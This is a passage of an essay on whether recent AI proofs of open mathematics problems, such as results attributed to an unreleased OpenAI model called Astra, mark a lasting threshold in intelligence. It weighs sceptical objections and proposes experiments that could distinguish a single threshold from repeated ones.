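| Yang–Mills existence proof | Yes | No, if Witten is right | Too early to tell |
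| Hundreds of proofs in one autumn | Yes | Only with a deadline | Too early to tell |

The "early signs" come from OpenAI's statement in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the unit-distance result has already inspired further work. The company's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger candidate for open-endedness. The hypothesis says there is a limit to how fast any algorithm can solve a certain logic puzzle. Hundreds of papers assume it, so a disproof would reopen many questions about what computers can do efficiently. Two of the hypothesis's original proposers have joined the group examining the result, but SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the group doesn't regard its participation as certification of the result.

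The last row of the table describes the most impressive feat, because no number of mathematicians could have written hundreds of such proofs in a few weeks. But nobody needed the proofs by October, so by the standard applied to the faster calculator, this is an improvement in degree, not in kind.

### The sceptical reading

Astra learned from human mathematics, and in the Erdős trial it also had 476,000 papers to consult, so sceptics can reasonably say that such systems depend on human work. This makes it harder to credit the results to greater intelligence rather than to better memory and more patience. But it doesn't show that the results must stay within human reach. The engineers who sent people to the Moon had also learned nearly everything they knew from others, and AlphaZero surpassed human players without learning from any human games.

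They can also object that the successes come from closed domains, where an AI can make thousands of attempts and check which one worked. Few questions in medicine or politics allow this. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even in mathematics, much of the difficulty is finding the right questions, which Erdős had already supplied. I would add that the Lean requirement can also hide successes, because the budget may run out before a model finishes formalising a correct argument.

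Like Kelly, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, describes intelligence as having many dimensions. It goes further by arguing that more intelligence isn't always useful, because extra abilities use energy and extra information takes time to sift. A system with every ability at its maximum might take so long to compute an answer to climate change that the answer came too late, while a more limited system might lack an ability that the problem required. The chapter also argues that there is no good reason to assume that fluency in language will lead to scientific creativity.

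The mathematical results have weakened that last point, since general-purpose models have now done creative work in at least one science. The chapter's argument about coordination is better. Poverty and climate change persist partly because many parties acting in their own short-term interest would have to change what they do. A solution must persuade them, be morally acceptable and arrive in time. There may be no such solution, in which case greater intelligence couldn't find one. But inventions sometimes reduce the amount of agreement needed to solve a problem, as a very cheap source of clean energy would, and the chapter accepts that such an invention is possible. The chapter mainly argues against promises of benefits large enough to justify great risks. The precedent argument promises no benefits, so it could hold even if the chapter is entirely right.

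### What would tell the hypotheses apart

So far, no AI result clearly passes the reach test unless the test includes a deadline. This is likely if there is a single threshold, but it is almost as likely if thresholds repeat, because AI systems are ahead of people only in some fields and have been for only a short time. If the chance of seeing no clear case by now were 95 percent under a single threshold and 85 percent under repeated ones, the likelihood ratio would be 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1, which is very weak evidence for a single threshold. If AI systems had been well ahead of people in every science for thirty years, the chance under repeated thresholds might be 20 percent, and the lack of a clear case would favour a single threshold by nearly five to one.

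Defenders of the repeating hypothesis therefore can't give this reply forever. As with elephants and crows, they should say in advance how large a lead would count.

Giving weaker models far more computing could provide some evidence much sooner. If GPT-5.6 Sol with a budget of $30,000 per problem solved what Astra solves for $300, extra computing would be making up for lower ability, and the case for a single threshold would be stronger. If no budget were enough, that would favour the repeating hypothesis. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a report that Sol and Claude Fable had both reproduced one of Astra's August results in their ordinary chat interfaces, which hints at the first outcome. But whoever gave them the problem already knew that an AI could solve it, which is valuable information.

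A second experiment would keep some AI proofs sealed and see whether mathematicians found their own. Something close to this happened by accident with the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone result amid rumours of an AI proof, so people were evidently still making progress on the problem. If mathematicians regularly reached the sealed results within a decade or two, the AI systems would only have been faster. If they failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because failing for twenty years doesn't prove that people would fail forever. The failure would be stronger evidence of a new kind of outcome if experts who later opened the proofs found a concept that no earlier research had been leading towards.

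If mathematicians turn the proofs that nobody understands into ordinary textbook arguments over the next few years, the proofs will have been badly written human mathematics. But if the best mathematicians still can't follow good explanations of them after decades, even though Lean confirms every step, that would be the first direct evidence of the cognitive closure that McGinn proposed.

Outside mathematics, the clearest evidence for the repeating hypothesis would be a working device or treatment that used a phenomenon nobody had thought to use, in a field where people had searched hard for a long time. It would also count as evidence if an AI system met a deadline that no number of human researchers could meet, for example by designing a vaccine in time to stop a fast-moving epidemic.
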